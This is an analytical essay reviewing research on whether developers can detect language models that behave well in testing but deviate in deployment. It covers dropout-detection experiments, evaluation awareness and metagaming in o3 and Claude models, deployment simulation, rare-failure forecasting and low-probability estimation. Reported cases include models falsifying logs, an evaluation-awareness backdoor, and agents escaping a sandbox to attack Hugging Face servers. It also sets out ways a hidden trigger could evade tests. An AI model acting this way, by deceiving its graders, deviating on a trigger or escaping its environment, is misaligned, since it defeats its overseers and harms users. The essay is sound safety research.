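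Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. They showed each model two sentences, applied dropout or random noise to its activations on one of them, and asked which one they had disturbed. Every model reached at least about 80% accuracy once the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%. An Olmo model did better than chance straight after pretraining, and its later versions exceeded 95%.

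Naming the disturbance was much harder. Most models did only slightly better than chance at telling dropout from noise, though two Qwen models improved steadily as the disturbance grew. According to their documentation, none of the eight was trained with either disturbance. Fornasiere and colleagues don't know how the models connect what they detect with the terms "dropout" and "noise".

The deployment format would be an awkward trigger for the rare-input argument. Suppose developers use dropout throughout pretraining, and an agent deviates only when dropout is off. The training loss would never include a deviation, but the agent would deviate on ordinary text in deployment, and comparing the text of training and deployment inputs would show no shift. The bound remains true if an input includes the state of the network as well as the text, but then every deployment input has probability zero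 in training.

Developers can partly check for this because they normally measure loss on held-out text with dropout switched off, and an agent that deviated on ordinary text would visibly raise that loss. An agent that waited for both dropout to be off and an opportunity to arise would pass. The models' sensitivity also varied a great deal. The lowest dropout rate detected was about 1% for one Qwen model and 36% for Seed-OSS-36B, and few developers would train with a rate that high. Many recent language models are trained without dropout, so they don't have this signal.

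### Models that think about how they are graded

A model can recognise a test without deciding to misbehave outside it, and the evidence linking the two is mixed. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and others at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that o3 sometimes remarked in its written reasoning that a task looked like a test of alignment. Adding or removing such remarks changed how often it took covert actions. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) note in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that a later study of open models found at most small effects from the same kind of intervention.

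In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI traced where this reasoning came from. Metagaming means reasoning about rewards, grading or monitoring that lie outside the story of the task. The share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during the part of its reinforcement learning that trained only capabilities, even though that training contained no alignment tests. Over the same period, the model did not get significantly better at identifying which transcripts were real when researchers asked, so it was probably using an existing ability more often.

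The incentives in the task also mattered. In one version of a test, o3 learned that scoring too well on a set of questions would stop its deployment, and its reasoning about evaluations increased over training. In a second version, a low score would stop its deployment, and this reasoning did not increase. The pattern resembles the decision rule, which depends on the stakes and not the layout, although a model that reasons about why a scenario is odd would produce it too.

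Behaviour did not consistently improve or worsen as metagaming increased. In a task where the model had to report its own answers to a safety board, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated during capability training and ended about where it began. In a task that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between the end of capability training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

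A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified test situations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Yet the rate at which the models mentioned being tested without prompting fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

Metagaming seems to be rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of its internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of the assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The model did not show awareness of being in deployment in any of the confirmed cases. That is mildly reassuring about current models, but the searches could only find what the models wrote down.

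OpenAI's main concern is a model that behaves well because it believes someone is watching. Such a model might infer from a customer's strict data-retention rules that nobody was likely to read its logs. If the ferry company's system prompt mentioned such rules, that one line of ordinary prose could trigger different behaviour in every conversation with the company's customers. Most chat transcripts in post-training would lack such a line.

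Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Fornasiere and colleagues cite the cybersecurity test in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and went on attacking the servers of Hugging Face, a real company, while reasoning about how to satisfy the test's grader. A patient agent following the decision rule would have behaved well whenever it suspected a test, but these agents did real harm partly because they were trying to pass one.

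### A rule that did not reach every format

One experiment shows a model applying a learned rule to a category it has to infer. Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a fictional family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. Further training discouraged the model from discussing evaluations in its reasoning. The sign then indicated whether the model had concluded that it was being evaluated.

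With no system prompt, the model added the sign to 90.8% of its answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and to 7.7% of its answers to real user messages. It never added the sign on HarmBench, a well-known test made up of harmful requests. When the system prompt said the interaction was an evaluation, the rate on HarmBench rose to 94.3%. So the model had learned the rule, but the category it inferred without being told was closer to "exam question" than to "evaluation".

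Donnelly and colleagues tried to read the model's conclusion from its internal activity using ten probes and two other families of methods, all built from the original model, but none reliably predicted whether the sign would appear. The sign was a simple, deliberately trained behaviour with conspicuous cues, so an inner agent's private conclusion would presumably be harder to find.

The model rarely applied its rule in agent tasks. Even with the statement in the system prompt, the sign appeared in only 6.3% of answers on AgentHarm, which gives a model tools and harmful tasks, and in 0.4% of answers in simulated workplace scenarios. The model had learned its rule from documents about evaluations in general, and its further training drew on a variety of benchmarks. An inner agent that had adopted the rule "act when in real use" during pretraining might apply it just as unevenly, and fail to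 act in the agent formats where it had the most to gain.

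## Can the rate of deviation in deployment be measured?

Developers can run a model in a new deployment format before release and count how often it deviates. What they learn doesn't depend on how common the format was in pretraining. Critics of the rare-input argument say that nobody can check this rate after a large enough shift in inputs, but that is true only of people who have nothing except the training loss.

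### Tests without a failure

Suppose a model fails on a share q of inputs, and developers test it on n random inputs. The chance of seeing no failures is about e^(−nq), by the same formula as for inputs missing from a training run, and it falls to 5% when nq is about 3. Developers who run n tests without a failure can therefore be 95% confident that q is below about 3/n.

With 100,000 tests and no failures, the limit is 0.00003. The format-share formula gave no limit for a format that made up one in a hundred million training inputs, so a modest amount of testing gives a better limit than the rare-input bound there. Where the bound does work, it is hard to match by testing. Developers would need 15 million tests without a failure to reach the one in five million of the running example. A limit of 0.00003 still allows 30,000 failures in a billion uses.

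These figures assume independent tests and perfect graders. If the 100,000 conversations share 50 system prompts and the trigger is in the system prompt, developers have effectively tested only 50 cases, and the limit is about 0.06. If the tests are independent but graders notice only one failure in ten, the limit is 0.0003. Graders might never notice an agent that only nudged its users' opinions.

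The limit is even higher if the agent can recognise tests, because only the tests it mistakes for real use provide evidence. If it recognises 99% of the 100,000 tests, the other 1,000 give a limit of 0.003.

The limit also applies only to the distribution that developers sampled. To extend it to deployment, they must apply the ratio rule again, with the tests in place of the training data. If no input is more than ten times as common in deployment as in testing, the limit in deployment is 0.0003. If the tests cannot contain some input, such as one with the factors of RSA-2048, the ratio is infinite, as it was for pretraining.

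Sampling therefore works well for detecting frequent errors in a new format. If a model were often confused or careless in a new chat template, it would show within a few thousand tests. But an inner agent that waits for a rare trigger would pass them all.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Developers have to extrapolate less from tests that closely resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to build such a test at OpenAI in 2026. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model graded it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, which they could then check by grading the new model's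 real conversations in the same way.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. The table gives some of the results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
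|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treated as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is impressive because the simulation predicted the tripling of the rate almost exactly. The worst forecast, in the last row, was 21 times too low and predicted a fall when the rate tripled.

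Williams and colleagues compared the simulation method with OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 comparable cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times, which is close to chance. Over all 27 comparable cases, the simulation was correct 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times, so the simulation's advantage is mostly in predicting large changes.

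A forecast of no change was harder to beat. The simulation gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but was no better on average. GPT-5.4 behaved much like its predecessor in many categories, which favours a forecast of no change. But such a forecast cannot predict a new problem, and the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

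Williams and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so the model and conversations matched real use and any remaining error came from the test software. The software accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. So changes in what users wrote caused less error than small differences in how the tests ran, which developers can fix.

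This is good news about gradual shifts between one release and the next. To give some idea of how a larger shift affects accuracy, Williams and colleagues replayed conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, when people were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent conversations. But both collections consist of chats, and the main study left out coding agents, business customers and traffic from other companies' software. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what models can do.

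### Simulating what tools return

Conversations in which the model uses tools are harder to replay. Suppose the ferry company's new assistant looks up a booking that the old one ignored. The old transcript contains no result for that request. The developers could let the new model use the live booking system, but then it might cancel real bookings during the test.

Williams and colleagues had another language model make up the tool results. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the relevant files as they stood at the time, a database of past requests and results, and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 transcripts of OpenAI employees working with a coding agent. A judge model then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these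 resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This is a much better result than Ahlqvist and colleagues got with invented audits inside a real coding product, probably because Williams and colleagues started from real tasks, which made the content realistic as well as the format. However, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge, tuned the instructions for both judge and simulator over eight rounds, and used only transcripts for which they had the full state of the code. A more capable model might notice differences that this judge missed.

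In ordinary chat, a separate detector classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of OpenAI's traditional evaluations. If an agent's own judgement were similar, nearly every simulated conversation would be evidence about its behaviour in real use.

Deployment simulation answers much of the critics' objection for formats already in use. An unused format has no conversations to replay, so developers would have to invent some or begin with a limited release. Simulation could also miss a patient agent, because replayed conversations can't contain next year's news, and a simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million.

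Even detecting a new kind of misbehaviour requires it to occur at a fairly high rate. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Allowing for up to ten unknown kinds of misbehaviour, they calculated that it could reliably detect rates of 0.00286% or more. This threshold is about seven times the 3/n limit for the same sample. A rate just below 0.00286% would produce about 28,000 cases in a billion conversations.

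### Forecasting from near misses

A test can show how close a model came to failing even when the model behaved well. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test set. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model responds with a particular bad output. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 and complies once, the request's elicitation probability is 0.1%.

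The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to grow predictably with the size of the set. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores in the test set to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high, then extend the line to predict the highest score in a larger set.

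Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has one of 1%. The logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so a tenfold increase in queries shrank the logarithm's magnitude by a third. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%. A developer who had run only the 1,000 tests would therefore have good reason to expect some queries in a larger deployment to elicit the behavior far more often than any test query did.

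In one set of experiments, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The queries asked how to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

They also gave a model 100,000 system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match its behavior in more open-ended situations.

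Both experiments drew test and deployment queries from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues say they did not study distribution shift. These forecasts can get much worse under such a shift, as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* found when its test and deployment tasks came from different families.

The method also requires failures to have near misses, which is plausible for a model that imperfectly refuses dangerous requests. The switching model has none, because it matches the honest model exactly until its trigger appears. A straight line through its ten worst test scores would therefore forecast the honest model's failures. The same would be true of an agent that strictly followed the decision rule and was confident which side of the threshold each input was on.

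### When the test set lacks a kind of failure

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, found that fitting a line to the top few scores tends to make this kind of forecast too high, for almost any number of tests a developer would choose. This errs on the side of caution. The shape of the score distribution can add to the excess or partly cancel it.

The exception is a rare group of inputs with a much higher risk than the rest. If the test set contains none of them but deployment includes some, the line describes only the ordinary inputs and the forecast is too low. In one of their experiments, such inputs made up about 0.15% of the distribution, so a test set contained 0.15 of them on average and a deployment set about three. The test set therefore had about an 86% chance of containing none, and the deployment set had about a 95% chance of containing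 at least one.

A deviation set is a rare, high-risk group of this kind. A chat template could also be one if the developers forgot to test it, but they could fix that once someone pointed it out.

Schwarzer and Niekum proposed fine-tuning the model so that its failures become easier to forecast. The training penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and what happens in a simulated deployment set. They added a rule that training may not make any input riskier, because a model can become more predictable by getting worse. In a simplified example without the rule, the worst prompt had a forecast failure probability of 35% before training, while the actual probability was 93%. After training, both were about 98%.

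In the password game, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters was given a one-token password and told never to reveal it. Most test prompts were hand-written attempts to extract the password. A few contained strings that a search program had optimised against the model, and these were usually missing from the test set. After fine-tuning, the forecast error on passwords that the model had not trained on was about 60 times smaller, and the model's chance of revealing the password on the worst prompt fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. Ordinary fine-tuning against leaks reduced the leaks just as much, but it reduced the forecast error less than 20-fold and changed the model's behaviour in normal conversation more than 100 times as much.

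In the gridworld experiment, a small network had to reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid without stepping on traps. Most layouts had no traps, and a few had many. Schwarzer and Niekum measured regret, which is how far the network's expected result fell short of the best possible one. Their fine-tuning reduced the worst regret to less than a third of its original value. It also reduced the forecast error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary fine-tuning did. With a simple statistical correction to the forecasts, the error fell 52-fold, compared with 26-fold for ordinary fine-tuning with the same correction.

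Both experiments are small, and both rare groups are artificial. In a brief trial with an eight-billion-parameter model, the improvement was smaller, mostly because the original forecasts had been better. More importantly for an inner agent, the training needs a simulated deployment set that contains the rare inputs. Schwarzer and Niekum could build one because they had made the optimised strings and the trap layouts themselves, but a developer with a set of inputs containing the agent's trigger would already have found the problem.

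### Estimating the chance of a failure nobody has found

The Alignment Research Center has been working on methods that would not need an example of the failure. Its paper *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines the task as estimating how likely a model is to produce a bad output, given a distribution of inputs and a test for bad outputs, when that probability is too small for sampling to detect. Researchers can make this estimate in two main ways.

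Importance sampling estimates the rate of a rare failure by making the failure more common in the samples and then correcting for the change. Suppose a model fails on every input that begins with a certain word and on no others. One input in a million begins with that word. Researchers could sample from an altered distribution in which half the inputs do. This makes the word 500,000 times as common, so they count each failure as two millionths of a failure. Half the samples fail, so the estimated failure rate is one in a million. However, researchers have to know which inputs to make more common. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* points out that this is at least as hard as finding an input on which the model fails.

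Activation extrapolation uses the model's internal activity instead. In the main version, researchers record the activity just before the output for n ordinary inputs and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. They combine every first part with every second part and count how many of the n² combinations would produce the bad output. With 65,000 inputs, this gives more than four billion combinations. These may include a failure that needs two unusual conditions at once, even when none of the inputs met both.

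The Center tested both approaches on language models with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any commercial model. The bad output was a particular token with a true probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times. Importance sampling did best, followed by activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling.

The Center nevertheless prefers to work on methods that use the model's internals, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a failing input. For example, if a program scrambles its input with a cryptographic hash function, finding an input that gives one particular output would take impractically long. Estimating the probability of that output is easy, though, because all outputs are about equally likely. Finding an input that triggers an agent waiting for the factors of RSA-2048 is similarly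 difficult.

### Progress up to 2026

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, give reason to doubt the original ranking. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest outputs. Before scoring the estimates, the Center had adjusted them all with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real deployment.

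They introduced a score that works without this adjustment, and a new method that estimates the probability of a rare event in steps. If a one-in-a-billion event is the last of nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened, researchers can estimate each step's probability from a moderate sample and multiply the results. The method applies this to internal activity by repeatedly moving towards activity that would produce the bad output while staying close to what is typical.

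When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, activation extrapolation could do better, because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for a hidden agent would probably prefer to penalize underestimates more, since a false alarm leads to an investigation, while an underestimate could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

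The Center moved to simpler networks and a more ambitious goal. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that estimates a network's average output from its parameters, without running it on any inputs, and is substantially more efficient than sampling. But the method applies to wide networks whose parameters are still random, which can't contain an inner agent because they haven't learned anything.

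Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how the pieces would fit together. Researchers would watch training to detect each new structure as it forms, use that knowledge to improve the estimate, combine the estimate with a description of the inputs, and then train the model until the estimated chance of catastrophe was acceptably low. The essay says that improving the estimate this way doesn't yet work, and that nobody at the Center fully understands even one non-trivial example of it.

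### Choosing a distribution that contains the trigger

All of these methods estimate a probability under some distribution, so researchers still have to choose that distribution, but they no longer need to produce the trigger itself. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that looks for clues to the date in everything it reads, behaves well as long as it thinks the year is before 2032, and then does something completely different.

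Testers could give a model fake newspaper articles from 2032, but an intelligent model would probably notice details that didn't fit together, which might include an implausible name for the president. With a good estimator, the testers could fill in the details at random, because the distribution would include a convincing combination even if they never sampled it. Suppose the model concludes that it is 2032 only if three internal checks all succeed. If each succeeds on one input in 1,000, independently of the others, all three succeed on one in a billion. An estimator that accounted for how the checks combine would detect the danger even if the testers never sampled a convincing article.

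Suppose researchers choose a distribution so broad that no input is more than a trillion times as common in deployment as it is there. If they estimate that the model deviates on one in 10^18 inputs from that distribution, then under the ratio rule it can deviate on at most one in a million in deployment. No amount of ordinary testing could establish a rate as low as one in 10^18. Low-probability estimation could therefore answer the critics even for a format that developers had not yet designed, as long as the distribution gave that format some probability.

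Choosing such a distribution is the hard part. Random strings of tokens include every possible input, but a realistic conversation of a thousand tokens is so improbable among them that the ratio would have thousands of digits. The past conversations that OpenAI replays are realistic but may omit the trigger. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that its ideas would not detect every deceptive model. If the model can predict that it will receive a particular input and the testers can't construct that input, the estimate will miss the danger. The Center hopes to describe the inputs at least as well as the model can, by using the information in the model about what it will encounter.

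Hilton suggests that researchers might sometimes be able to describe the distribution without being able to sample from it, for example as all inputs that a hash function maps to a long string of zeros. "All inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048" would be a similar description, and it resembles the pseudo-inputs in relaxed adversarial training. No experiment has yet estimated how a language model behaves on inputs that researchers could describe but not sample.

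The Center worries less about the real mix of inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View* notes that nobody can work out from theory how often people ask for help with homework rather than relationships, so researchers have to sample. It treats sampling as safe because real-world data has not been shaped to fool anyone, whereas training may have shaped a model to look good. That reasoning works for ordinary users but is weaker for an agent transcript, where the model writes much of what it later reads.

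### Whether the obstacles are permanent

The theorems on learning under shift rule out guarantees from training examples alone, but they don't apply to someone who can also inspect the network. Even with that access, there is almost certainly no feasible way to accurately estimate how often an arbitrary program produces a certain output. The Center replies that researchers don't need accurate estimates. If a harmless model would have to make 20 independent errors to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1% chance, the chance of all 20 is 10^−40. A model that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe would do so far more often, so researchers could tell the two apart even if their estimates were wrong by many factors of ten.

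Crude estimates can also fail badly, because they usually treat the parts of a network as independent. The Center gives the example of a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input, computes it again and checks whether the two results agree, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time and doesn't recognise the function will treat the results as separate coin flips and estimate that they agree half the time. An inner agent whose parts worked together could cause similar errors, which could make it look safer than it was.

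The most serious obstacle comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it does on each input. If a network's parameters hid an agent in that way, inspecting the finished network would be no better than testing it. The Center proposes watching the network during training, before the structure is hidden. A developer who kept only the finished model might therefore never be able to settle the question, while one who followed the whole training run perhaps could.
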